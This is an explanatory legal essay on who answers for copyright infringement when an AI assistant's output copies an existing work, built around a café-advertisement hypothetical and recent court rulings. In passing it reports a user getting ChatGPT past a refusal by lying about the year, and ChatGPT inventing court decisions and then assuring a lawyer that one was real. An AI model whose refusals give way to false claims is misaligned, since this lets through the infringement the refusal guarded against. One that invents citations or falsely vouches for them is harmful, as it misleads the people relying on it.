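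A prompt can steer a system toward a work even when its wording excludes that work. A user of the image generator Midjourney asked for "a golden robot which is not c3po" and got a robot resembling C-3PO, the *Star Wars* character. The user appears to have been trying to avoid the character, but Lee and colleagues note a tenable argument that someone who types the character's name knows the system is likely to draw it. ChatGPT at first refused another user's request for pictures of the comic-strip characters Calvin and Hobbes, then drew them after the user lied about the current year to make the strip seem out of copyright. That user clearly chose the protected work, but the initial refusal also suggests that the service could to some extent recognize what it should not produce.

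In variant A, the café owner named a singer, which is less specific than naming Elsa. Copyright does not protect a singer's general style, so she may have been asking for something lawful. Still, she narrowed the field from all music to one singer's repertoire, and the service narrowed it to one song. A finding against both the owner and the provider is easier to defend here than in the original example, especially if the provider had tuned its model on that singer's recordings.

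The important fact in variant B is that the provider's own search identified the song. The argument that the provider made the copy is therefore at least as strong as when the song comes from the model's weights, and the provider's logs would make it easier to prove. If the café owner had pasted in a link to the song, she would be more like the customer who brings a page to the photocopier.

The analysis changes again when one person supplies both the model and the instruction. Lee and colleagues compare this to the case over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", in which the court held Harrison liable for subconsciously copying "He's So Fine", a song he knew. They liken the model's internals to the contents of Harrison's memory, and hold the person who starts the generation responsible for the output. They concede that this rule may not be entirely fair, and say it was not entirely fair to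 Harrison either. They mainly have in mind a developer generating samples for its own website, but the reasoning would also seem to cover a café owner who downloads an open model and runs it on her own computer. She would know no more about the training data than before, yet no service provider would be involved in generating the output.

A court might also look for volition in the machine. Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer, in *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (2019), distinguish the conscious side of a mental state from its function, the part it plays in producing behavior. A court should decide which one a legal rule concerns before concluding that no machine could satisfy it. If volition in copyright law is about function, such as selecting one item from many, an automated system might have it. Lee and colleagues take it as obvious that ChatGPT has no volition of its own. Whether a machine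 has volition may matter less in practice than it sounds, because a machine has no money and someone would still have to answer for it. But the functional view would undermine the line that *Cablevision* drew between an employee who carries out a request and a machine that obeys a command.

American courts have not yet settled these questions for generative AI. According to Lemley and Cooper, more than a hundred pending lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright, and a growing number of them concern outputs. In two 2025 rulings, a federal court in New York declined to dismiss claims that outputs of OpenAI's models were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works, which allows the claims to continue but doesn't decide who wins.

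### The control test in Munich

The Munich Regional Court was much firmer on November 11, 2025, when it held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. GEMA had sued over lyrics by nine German songwriters, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that users should answer for the outputs because they produce them by writing the prompts. The court rejected this because OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and determined the models' architecture. OpenAI was therefore responsible for the memorization, and its models had the decisive influence on the outputs. The court left room for a different answer where a user provokes the output.

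The Munich court differed most clearly from the American approach in how it treated the prompts. The prompts were requests for the words of particular songs, which makes them much closer to "elsa and anna from frozen" than to "heroic princesses". Under Lee and colleagues' first category, a user who wrote such prompts would likely be the direct infringer. The court nevertheless attributed the output to the company, because the model supplied all of the lyrics in response to a short question that contained none of them.

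On this reasoning, the café owner did not make the tune. The result is probably the same in Variant A, since naming a singer is less specific than naming a song, and the court did not treat even the song requests as provocation. A user who pasted in half the lyrics and repeatedly asked for the rest, or who lied to get past a refusal, would be more likely to fall under the exception. It is unclear how much pressure amounts to provocation.

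The Munich judgment against Suno of July 31, 2026 shows how that uncertainty could matter, because GEMA had put the songs' titles and lyrics into its prompts. This helps Suno's argument, since a user who provides the title and lyrics and keeps trying until a match appears has contributed far more than someone who asks for an original tune. But the lyrics do not contain the melody, so the prompt alone cannot explain any match in the music. Long and complex matches are good evidence of what the weights contain, but much weaker evidence of who should answer when an ordinary user receives a copied song by accident.

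Neither Munich judgment was final when the court delivered it, so higher German courts may yet alter the test.

Control is also harder to assign when several companies share it. OpenAI both trained its models and offered them to the public. If the café owner had used an advertising app built on another company's model, the app's maker would have controlled the service and perhaps the instructions behind it, but not the training data. Lee and colleagues would not treat a company that merely deploys someone else's finished model as a direct infringer for the training, though it might be an indirect one. A court applying the Munich reasoning would have to decide whether running the service is enough to make a company responsible, or whether responsibility lies with whoever chose the training data. In variant B the training data is not at issue, so control would depend on the design and operation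 of the search.

### Who answers for a trade mark in an output

An English court considered a similar argument about users in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided in November 2025. Getty licenses photographs and puts watermarks on its previews. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, produced pictures with imitations of Getty's "Getty Images" and "iStock" watermarks. Getty claimed that this infringed its trade marks. Stability AI replied that users controlled the outputs through their prompts.

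The judge rejected the argument that users, rather than Stability AI, were using the marks. Stability AI had trained the model and offered it to the public. It also controlled the training images the watermarks came from, and could have filtered them out. Getty won only partly on this point, and the judge described the infringement as historic and very limited in scope.

The Getty case is in one respect closer to the café example than the Munich lyrics case is. A person who asks for a picture almost never wants a stock agency's watermark across it, just as the café owner does not want someone else's song. The watermark comes from the training data, and the user contributes nothing to it. However, the claim over the watermarks was about the use of a sign in the course of trade, which is a trade mark question, and not about who copied a work, which is a copyright question. Getty had dropped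 its copyright claim over outputs before judgment, so the English court did not decide who copies a photograph when a user's prompt leads to a near-duplicate.

### Whether the weights are themselves a copy

The Munich and London courts disagreed about whether a model is itself a copy. The Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in a form from which its service could reproduce them, and that this was already a reproduction under copyright law. It also held that the exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyze them, did not cover this memorization. The London court held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights neither stored nor reproduced them.

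The courts may have disagreed partly because the cases differed. The Munich case concerned song lyrics that a language model reproduced on request, while the London case concerned an image model and a British rule about importing and dealing in infringing copies. But the courts also started from different ideas of storage. One idea is that a work is stored whenever a machine can reliably produce it again, so the form of the numbers inside matters little; the other is that storage requires something recognizable as the work, which a set of statistical weights is unlikely to contain.

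Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work in the model's outputs. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B would presumably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book but, based on the same experiment, not of *Sandman Slim*.

If a model contains a copy of a work, creating the model directly infringes copyright. So does copying the weights, for example when a business downloads an open model to its own server. Lemley and Cooper point out that this holds even if no user ever asks for the work and the model never generates it. Fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, may still excuse the copy. If the model contains only information that a system could use to assemble the work when given particular prompts, the output may infringe, but the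 model itself probably does not.

No US court had confronted the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. Judges had rejected the broader claim that training alone makes a model an infringing adaptation of every work in its training data. The Copyright Office considers anything contained in the weights a fixed copy, a position Lemley and Cooper criticize for lacking support in case law. They also consider their own prediction unsatisfying as policy. One problem is that a model's legal status could change when someone discovers a better extraction method, even though the model has not changed.

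A finding that the weights contain the song would mean that the developer made a copy before the café owner wrote her instruction. The bookstore comparison would then hold, since the pirated edition would have been on the shelf. She could point to her own experience as evidence. If a vague request for an original tune produced the song, extracting it does not seem to have been difficult, although one chance output proves less than a result she can repeat. But her tune would still be a second copy, and a court would still have to decide who made it.

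None of this helps with variant B. The assistant took the song from the web, and the weights might contain no trace of it.

### A chatbot, a news site and some dolphins

*Like Company v. Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns retrieval. Like Company runs ad-funded Hungarian news sites, one of which reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to put dolphins in an aquarium beside Lake Balaton. A user named the site and the singer and asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article. The chatbot gave a summary, and Like Company sued Google.

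Of the four questions the Hungarian court referred to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the fourth concerns users most directly. According to the Court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the question is whether a chatbot's provider reproduces a press publication when a user's instruction matches or refers to its text and the chatbot's response displays part or all of that publication. Google denied that it had reproduced anything. It argued, among other things, that most of the answer was invented, and that the service could display a modified version of an article if the user had put the original into the instruction.

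Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the summary contained considerable invented detail, including a pool 25 metres long and public criticism of the plan, none of which was in the article.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered an opinion on November 3, 2026. An Advocate General advises the court independently, and the judges need not follow the opinion. They began deliberating only after it was delivered and will give judgment later. The case concerns a special right of press publishers, not copyright, so it applies to songs only by analogy. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes the case as covering only a specific part of the problems that generative AI raises.

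According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a Spanish-language press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Advocate General's view of infringement has two parts. The first is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, such as by getting around a paywall. The second is whether the answer merely relates facts or reuses the article's expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that Like Company's own example probably fails this test. The provider also generally makes an article available to the public when the article's expression is systematically recognizable in the answers users receive.

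In Szpunar's view, the provider is responsible for the copying if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not put in place suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Both conditions concern the provider, so they leave open whether a user who asks for a protected article by name shares the responsibility.

The second condition has a precedent in a 2021 ruling on YouTube and the file-hosting service Uploaded, in which the Court of Justice had to decide when a platform itself communicates its users' uploads to the public. The court gave weight to whether the operator had taken the technical precautions expected of a reasonably diligent business. It also held that terms of service telling users to respect other people's rights do not by themselves free a platform from liability. A similar clause in an assistant's terms would therefore be a weak defense against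 the song's owner, whatever effect it might have between the provider and the café owner.

In variant B, this approach favors holding the provider responsible more clearly than the volition test does. Fetching and reusing web pages is how a retrieval service works, so a court could find that the use is inherent in the business model. The user's general instruction would not help the provider, because even in *Like Company*, where the user's request named the publication, Szpunar did not treat the request as a reason to exempt the provider.

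The original example and variant A are less certain. A music generator is meant to produce new tunes, and its provider would say that copies are an unwanted by-product. The outcome would then depend on the second condition, whether the provider took credible steps to prevent copying, such as comparing outputs with known songs and blocking matches. If it did, it might escape responsibility for a copy that was produced anyway. Szpunar's approach thus brings something like fault into the decision about who acted, whereas the Munich court's reliance on control gives a careful provider no comparable way to avoid responsibility.

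### The user's side of the question in Europe

Even if the provider made the copy, the user may also be liable, since two people can infringe the same right. Szkalej considers how a user could defend herself when her output closely resembles an existing work. In Sweden, a striking likeness can shift the burden of proof to her, and she must then show that she likely created the work independently.

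In 1994 the Swedish Supreme Court decided a dispute between a designer who had drawn a fabric pattern of wild strawberries and a company that sold a fabric with cultivated strawberries. The court held that a striking resemblance can be strong evidence of imitation, so the alleged copier must show that independent creation is likely. The company succeeded because the court found its pattern different enough and accepted that it was a variation on a plum design the company had acquired in Hong Kong.

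Unlike a fabric designer, who can describe the steps that led to a pattern, the café owner can describe only her instruction. If a court considers all the circumstances objectively, including the training data, she would have to explain a process she never saw. Szkalej objects that she would in effect need to understand the system better than its developer does. He would judge independence from the user's point of view. Unless her prompt clearly refers to an existing work and asks the system to transform it, the result should count as independently created, even if that work was in the training data. She might then need to give the court only her prompts as proof.

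Szkalej gives the example of a careful user who asks for a plump version of Leonardo's *Mona Lisa*, which is long out of copyright, and unknowingly receives something like Fernando Botero's 1978 painting. A court that looked only at the training data and the likeness would treat this user as a copier. Under Szkalej's approach, the user could rebut that, though an art expert might have more difficulty because they are more likely to recognize a Botero.

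Szkalej acknowledges that strict liability favors the objective approach. To adopt his own approach, courts would have to give knowledge, intention or gross negligence more weight than copyright law usually does. He finds some support in *GS Media*, where the Court of Justice made liability for linking to unauthorized material depend partly on what the person posting the link knew. American law gives him less support, because the Ninth Circuit's instruction on works made by someone else depends on the creator's access to the song, not on what the buyer knew.

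On Szkalej's approach, the café owner in the original case could defend herself by producing the prompt in which she asked for an original tune. Her position would be much the same in variant B, because her prompt referred to no song and she did not initiate the search. It would be weaker in variant A, because the prompt names the singer. She would still have an argument, since a singer is not a work and she did not ask the assistant to transform any particular song.

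## Whether not knowing is an excuse

Szkalej would judge the café owner by what she asked for and what she could have known. American law is stricter, and her ignorance of the song does not defeat the claim against her, although it may reduce what she has to pay.

### George Harrison and the song he had forgotten

The best-known example is the case over Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". An earlier hit, "He's So Fine" by the Chiffons, repeats one short phrase four times and then a second short phrase four times. Neither phrase was new, but all the experts at the trial agreed that the sequence was highly unusual. Harrison used the same two phrases in the same order, with identical harmonies and a grace note (a quick ornamental note) at the same point.

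Judge Owen (1976), in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, found that Harrison had infringed an older song, even though Owen believed that neither Harrison nor the singer Billy Preston realized they were using it. When Owen questioned him, Harrison could not recall how the crucial notes took shape in the studio, and he accepted that Preston might have hit on some of them. Owen thought Harrison settled on those notes because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song that he no longer consciously remembered.

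Harrison's good faith made no difference to liability, but Owen still had to explain how Harrison could have copied the old song. He relied on Harrison's exposure to the Chiffons' record, which had spent five weeks at No. 1 in the United States and reached No. 12 in England while a Beatles song was No. 1 there.

The café owner never heard the song, so her tune cannot have come from a forgotten memory of it. Any copying would have happened through the model's training data. Lee and colleagues compare a model's internals to Harrison's memory, but Harrison's memory was his own, while the café owner only has access to a system that another company trained. So although *Bright Tunes* rules out the defense that she meant no harm, it does not establish that she copied anything.

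Cases about publishers come closer to the café owner's situation. In *De Acosta v. Brown* (1944), the federal appeals court in New York held a magazine publisher liable for printing a story that its author had taken from someone else's unpublished screenplay, although the publisher knew nothing about the copying. The café owner does much the same when she publishes an advertisement with a tune that was copied before it reached her.

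*Bright Tunes* applies more directly to variant A. If the user knows the singer's work well enough to name the singer, she may have heard the song once and forgotten it. Sincerely denying that she copied it would then not excuse her, as it did not excuse Harrison.

### What innocence is worth in damages

A copyright owner who wins can ask for actual losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages, a sum that the court sets within fixed limits. The limits depend partly on what the infringer knew. In the text published by the U.S. Copyright Office, section 504(c) of the copyright statute sets them as follows:

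| Finding | Who must prove it | Award for each work infringed |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement | The infringer | The court may go as low as $200 |
| Neither innocent nor willful | Nobody | $750 to $30,000 |
| Willful infringement | The copyright owner | The court may go as high as $150,000 |

The award is per work, so an advertisement that uses one song produces one award even if a million people see it.

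To count as innocent under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Copyright—Damages—Innocent Infringement*, the café owner must prove that she was not aware that her acts infringed and that she had no reason to believe they did. The first requirement depends on what she actually knew, but the second is objective, so she can fail it even if everyone believes she was unaware. If she proves both, the court may still decline to reduce the award.

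The reduction is also small. At the bottom of the range, innocence saves her $550, which is probably less than a lawyer would charge to argue the point. It may save her more on larger awards, because judges can consider good faith when setting any amount between the minimum and the maximum. But the court can order her to stop using the tune however innocent she was, and it can make her pay the owner's legal fees. If the owner asks for her profits instead of statutory damages, they need only prove her gross revenue. She then has to prove her expenses and how much of the revenue came from something other than the song, which may be most of it if her business sells coffee.

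Congress wrote a stronger excuse into the same section for a narrow group. A nonprofit library, school or archive pays no statutory damages if it reasonably believed its copying was fair use, and the same goes for its staff acting in the course of their work. Public broadcasters have a similar protection for some uses. A small business with an equally reasonable belief gets at most the discretionary reduction.

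Tonya Evans (2017), in *User "Safer Harbor" from Statutory Damages*, argues for extending the mandatory reduced award to people who infringe by accident and stop promptly once told, provided that their use is noncommercial or causes little or no economic harm. Evans had earlier proposed protecting such users from liability altogether, with a safe harbor like those that online service providers already have. The café owner fits the description of an accidental infringer, but she might fail the condition about harm. Songwriters commonly charge for the use of their songs in advertisements, so the song's owner can say that she cost them a fee.

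Evans also points out that an owner can get statutory damages and legal fees only if they registered the song with the Copyright Office before the infringement or within three months of publication. An owner who missed that deadline can recover only actual losses and the infringer's profits. This limit may protect the user more than her innocence does.

British law gives an innocent infringer more protection, but for a different kind of ignorance. Under section 97 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an infringer who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that copyright existed in the work owes no damages. The court can still grant other remedies, such as an injunction or an order to hand over profits. The rule most clearly helps someone who copies an old song in the reasonable belief that its copyright has expired. The café owner did not know the song existed, so she had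 no belief about it, and on a literal reading that satisfies the section. But a court could hold that anyone who uses a modern-sounding tune has reason to believe that somebody owns it. She would then have to explain why she thought this one was free to use.

### A copyright notice that she never saw

American law also requires courts to give no weight to an infringer's plea of innocence if the infringer had access to a published copy with a proper copyright notice, apart from an exception for nonprofits and public broadcasters. Section 401(d) of the statute applies this rule to copies that people can see, such as books and sheet music. Section 402(d), in the U.S. Copyright Office's text, applies it to "phonorecords", physical objects such as CDs that contain sound recordings.

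Downloading made it unclear what "access" means in section 402(d). Whitney Harper was 16 when she downloaded music from a file-sharing network. The CDs that the files came from carried copyright notices, and she did not dispute that she had access to them. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this access ruled out her innocence defense. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Justice Alito dissented in *Harper v. Maverick Recording Co* (2010). He thought that section 402(d) assumes that a person who copies from an object with a notice on it has reason to believe that copying is wrong. Someone who downloads a file generally sees no such object. He wrote that, on the Fifth Circuit's reading, infringers lose the defense if they could have found out that the work was under copyright, perhaps by searching online or looking for the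 CD in a shop. The Seventh Circuit had adopted a similar interpretation in 2005.

Even that broad reading depends on the infringer knowing which work to look up. Harper knew what songs she was downloading, but the café owner cannot look for the CD of a song she cannot identify. A court could apply that reading to her only by treating a song's wide circulation as access to every marked copy of it, and almost nobody could then plead innocence after copying a hit.

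The type of copyright notice matters too. When an assistant generates a new recording of an old melody, it copies the composition, not the original recording. The relevant notice is therefore probably the one on the sheet music, which most people who know the song have never seen.

A company that both trained the model and offers it is in a weaker position. If its training data included marked copies, it plainly had access to them and could hardly claim the reduction.

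A defendant can infringe by accident and still not count as innocent, as in the Ninth Circuit's *Equine Legal Solutions, PC v. Fireline Farms, Inc* (2026). Equine Legal Solutions licensed forms to Fireline Farms on terms that did not allow Fireline to post them online. Fireline posted them anyway, and Equine repeatedly told it to take them down. The infringements in dispute came from the fourth posting. The trial court found the infringements innocent and awarded $400. On July 13, 2026, the appeals court raised this to $1,500, the ordinary minimum of $750 for each of two infringements.

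The appeals court rejected Fireline's plea of innocence for two independent reasons. The forms carried proper copyright notices, so the plea could have no weight, and after so many complaints Fireline knew that posting the forms infringed copyright. The court accepted that the posting may have been careless rather than malicious. It left the award at the minimum because the infringements were unintentional in the ordinary sense and caused no discernible harm. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

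Neither reason applies to the café owner on the day she published the advertisement, because she had no marked copy and nobody had complained. If she then received a letter of complaint from the song's owner and left the advertisement up after reading it, or took it down and later posted it again, her position would be close to Fireline's.

### Whether a general warning gives every user reason to believe

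Rights holders can argue that no user of an AI assistant is an innocent infringer, because every user has reason to believe that her output may copy someone. Providers commonly warn in their terms that outputs may not be unique, and leave users to make sure they are allowed to use them. Lawsuits over copied outputs have also been in the news for years.

The argument needs three premises:

1. The user received the warning, or the law should treat her as if she had.
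2. A warning about outputs in general gives her a reason for concern about this output.
3. A reason to think that an output may infringe amounts to a reason to believe that it does.

The first premise is plausible for a business that accepted the provider's terms, though many people never read such terms. The second is true but establishes very little, because if one output in 1,000 contains a copy, the warning alerts the user only to a 0.1% chance that hers does. The third premise is the weak one, because the statute refers to reason to believe that the infringer's acts "constituted" an infringement, and a 0.1% chance is a reason to believe that they did not.

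The argument would also leave almost no one eligible for the reduction that Congress provided. A café that buys a jingle from a human composer knows that composers sometimes copy, occasionally without realizing it. If such general knowledge were enough, hardly any customer, broadcaster or record shop could be innocent.

The song's owner can strengthen the argument by comparing the two suppliers. A composer can usually say where a melody came from if a customer asks, but an assistant that reproduces a song from its weights has no record to consult. The café owner chose the assistant when she could have licensed a track from a music library. Buying from a seller who cannot explain where the goods came from does look less innocent than buying from one who can. But that comparison is persuasive because we think of stolen goods, where a missing explanation is itself suspicious. With a model, the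 explanation is missing for every tune, including the great majority that copy nothing, so its absence does not help her tell which tunes are copied.

A warning is more useful when the recipient can act on it. A visitor who is warned that a floor may be slippery can walk carefully, but the café owner who is warned that a tune may belong to someone doesn't know what to check. Provenance tools exist mainly for text and code, though she could hum the melody into a search Google introduced in 2020, which tries to identify songs that way. A match would be a strong reason to stop. Finding no match would mean less, especially if the song is obscure or the assistant changed the tune. A court might still come to expect businesses to run such a check once it becomes familiar and reliable enough, and a provider that recommended checking before publication would give users a way to act on its warning.

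Courts could also expect more from some users than from others. Alito observed that "reason to believe" is an objective standard but may allow for characteristics of the infringer, such as age. By the same reasoning, a court might find ignorance reasonable in a café but not in an advertising agency that regularly clears music for its clients and can pay an expert to compare melodies.

Particular facts matter more than the general warning. In variant A, the café owner has a specific reason to compare her tune with one singer's catalogue. In variant B, the assistant may show her a link to the page it used. If she sees the link and doesn't open it, she will have difficulty proving that she had no reason to believe anything was wrong. The same is true if an employee tells her the tune sounds familiar.

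### When ignorance is itself a fault

Philosophers have worked on the closely related question of when a person deserves blame for a wrong she did not know she was doing. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen. He did not know of the danger, but would have known if he had read a recent medical journal article. Smith separates the harmful treatment from the earlier failure to read, which she calls the "benighting act" because it left the doctor in the dark. His ignorance excuses him if that failure was not wrong. If it was, it is still hard to say whether he is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading.

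For the café owner, this approach depends on whether she failed to inquire at an earlier moment when she should have. Such a moment is difficult to find in the original example. She asked for something original, nothing about the tune suggested a source, and she probably would not have thought of the available checks or would have found nothing with them. In variant B, an obvious candidate is the moment she ignored the link. In variant C, she never heard the tune, so any fault must lie in the decision to let an agent publish it unheard.

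Gideon Rosen's *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) turns the same idea into a regress. A person who acts from ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant. She is to blame for that only if she was to blame for an earlier failure in some duty to look, ask or think. But she may have failed because she did not realize she had that duty, and then the same question arises about that ignorance. Rosen concludes that she is to blame only if the chain ends in something she did while knowing it was wrong. Since we can rarely be confident that it does, we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone who acted from ignorance.

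On this view, even the café owner who ignored the link might escape blame if it never occurred to her that links matter. Many people will find that too generous. We ordinarily blame a driver who did not check the mirror, whether or not the driver thought of checking it. The copyright statute follows the ordinary view. Its test is whether she had reason to believe that she was infringing, regardless of whether she understood that she ought to consider the question.

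The statute differs from both views on liability because it makes the café owner liable even if there was no earlier fault. The usual justification is that the songwriter is blameless too, and somebody has to bear the loss. That may be a good reason for making someone other than the songwriter pay, but it doesn't explain why the café owner should pay rather than the provider.

### False statements are easier to check

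Courts have been stricter with users who pass on falsehoods from an AI system, and with better reason. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user who had posted AI-generated videos about a livestreamer who had died. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the user's videos falsely portrayed the host as dependent on alcohol and pills and as pressured into 15-hour daily broadcasts. The host's agency had sued over damage to its own reputation. The court held that users must verify AI-generated content before publishing it. It also faulted the user for not citing sources or labeling the videos as AI-generated, and ordered an apology and compensation.

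A user who publishes a claim like that knows who it is about and what it alleges. She can look for a source, ask the agency, or leave the claim out if she finds no support. Some of the allegations, such as insomnia, were private matters that an outsider might never be able to confirm, but the user would at least know that she couldn't confirm them.

The presiding judge, Wu Jiao, went further and urged users to check AI-generated material to protect other people's copyright, reputation and privacy. That advice is much harder to follow, because the café owner could examine every note of her tune without finding anything that refers to the song. Labeling would not solve her problem either. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require users to declare AI-generated content when they publish it, but such a label does not identify whose work the AI copied.

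Lawyers who file invented court decisions have even less excuse. Anyone with a citation and access to a legal database can find out within minutes whether the decision exists, and American procedural rules already require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers have a duty to make sure their filings are accurate, and these two had stood by the decisions even after the other side and the court questioned them. Judges in several countries have since penalized lawyers for similar filings.

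*Walters v. OpenAI* began when Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and was told that the radio host Mark Walters was accused in it of embezzling money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl doubted the account, checked it, found that it was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the other signs in the conversation. It also found that Walters had not shown fault on OpenAI's part or any recoverable damages.

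The general warning helped the provider in *Walters* because Riehl had other material on the lawsuit and could compare the two. A provider that relies on a similar warning in a music case would shift the risk to a customer who usually has nothing to compare the output with. There are exceptions on both sides, since a user can search the web for a suspicious paragraph of text, and some false statements are impossible to check. In each case, the question is whether the user could have discovered the problem with reasonable effort.

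### Who made the source invisible

The café owner didn't know because her tune arrived without the title and songwriter's name that the song presumably had when it was published. Congress addressed a similar problem in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1202 of that law protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms on which others may use it. Larissa Bersh's *Beyond Infringement* (2026) explains that the law protects this information because, once a copy circulates online without it, people who receive the copy later cannot know what uses the author allows, and some will infringe without meaning to.

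Section 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing or altering the information without permission. It also forbids distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed the information. Maria Crusey, in *Section 1202(b) and AI*, notes that both AI developers and individual users could face claims. Awards range from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, and the minimum is more than three times the ordinary minimum for infringement.

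For a user, however, ignorance is a much better defense here than against a claim of infringement. A person who distributes a work is liable only if she knew that someone had removed the information, and knew or had reasonable grounds to know that distributing the work would help to cause or conceal an infringement. The café owner did not know that there was a songwriter, so she could not know that anyone had removed the songwriter's name.

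The provider is the more natural defendant, and programmers brought a claim of this kind in *Doe v. GitHub*. They had published code on GitHub under licenses that let others reuse it on certain conditions, usually including credit to the author. They alleged that the coding tools Copilot and Codex sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without that credit. Before the appeal, trial judges disagreed about whether an output had to be identical to the original for section 1202(b) to apply. The judge in this case thought it did and dismissed the claim.

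On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Judge Miller (2026) wrote for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the tools do not remove information from a copy of an existing work. By the programmers' own account, the tools "create new works that never contained that information". Similarly, someone who writes out a poem from memory and omits the poet's name has not removed the name from anything, although the written copy may infringe the poem's copyright.

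The distinction is a sensible reading of "remove", but it does not fully serve the purpose that Bersh describes, because the person who receives the code knows no more about its author than if someone had deleted the name from a file. After this ruling, section 1202(b) does not by itself require a provider to credit the source of a reproduced work, while the user who publishes the work is still strictly liable for infringement.

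CCIA, an industry association that filed a brief supporting GitHub's side, acknowledges in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the ruling does not protect all AI-generated code. Similarity between two works can still serve as circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information. The court declined to consider the programmers' other theory, that the companies removed the credits while preparing the training data, because the programmers had forfeited it. Another plaintiff could still raise that theory. The dismissed DMCA claim did not include the programmers' two breach-of-contract claims.

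The result may also differ when the assistant retrieves a song. In variant B, it fetched an existing copy, perhaps from a page with the songwriter's name at the top. If the system passed on the music and dropped the name, that looks much more like removal than anything in *Doe v. GitHub*, although the song's owner would still have to prove that the provider acted intentionally.

According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), Anthropic submitted the ruling the day after it was issued to support its request to dismiss music publishers' section 1202 claim over song lyrics. A hearing was set for October 21. In March 2025 the court in that case had noted that some of the model's outputs did credit the lyrics, which arguably undermined the claim that Anthropic removed credits by design. Bersh doubts that such credits help users much,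 because a user can confirm a credit only if she suspects that the output is a copy and finds the original herself.

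## When one party answers for another's infringement

Suppose a court finds that the café owner infringed the song's copyright and that the provider did not. If she proves that she infringed innocently, the award may be as low as $200, and a small café may be unable to pay a large award anyway. The song's owner will therefore want to hold the provider liable for her infringement. American courts recognize two grounds for this, contributory liability and vicarious liability. In March 2026, the Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove.

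### How the two doctrines differ

The copyright statute defines neither doctrine. Judges developed both, and for half a century they relied on definitions from *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1971. Under *Gershwin*, a contributory infringer was someone who knew of another person's infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it, as Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. *Cox* replaced that test with a narrower one based on intent.

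| | Contributory liability | Vicarious liability |
|---|---|---|
| What the song's owner must prove | The provider intended its service to be used for infringement | The provider had the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct, and a direct financial interest in it |
| Role of knowledge | Not enough by itself | Not required |
| Direct infringement by someone else | Required | Required |

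A claim can fail early for lack of a direct infringer. In March 2025 a federal court in California dismissed both kinds of claim in music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for the lyrics. At least some of their examples came from prompts that they or their investigators had written.

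The owner of the café song does not have that problem, because a real customer, the café owner, published an advertisement. But making the tune and publishing it are separate acts, and the provider was much more involved in making it than in publishing it.

### Video recorders and file sharing

The modern law of contributory infringement began with a case about the Betamax, a home video recorder. Universal and Disney sued its maker, Sony, because customers were recording television programs without permission. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Borrowing a principle from patent law, it held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

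The Court found two such uses. Some copyright owners, including the children's television host Fred Rogers, did not object to home recording. Rogers testified that he was glad for families to record his show and watch it together later. Recording a program to watch at another time was also fair use, even without permission.

*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005) concerned software that let users exchange files directly with each other, mostly copyrighted music and films. A lower court thought *Sony* protected the software's distributors because the software also had lawful uses. The Supreme Court held instead that *Sony* prevents a court from inferring that a company intended to cause infringement merely because it designed or sold a product with lawful uses, but does not protect the company when other evidence shows that intent. Ochoa lists the evidence in *Grokster*: the companies courted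 former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, did not try to develop filters, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The Court cautioned that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself.

The idea was old. In 1911 the Court had held a film company liable for an unauthorized film of the novel *Ben-Hur*. Cinemas, not the company, showed the film to the public, but the company had advertised it to the cinemas for that purpose.

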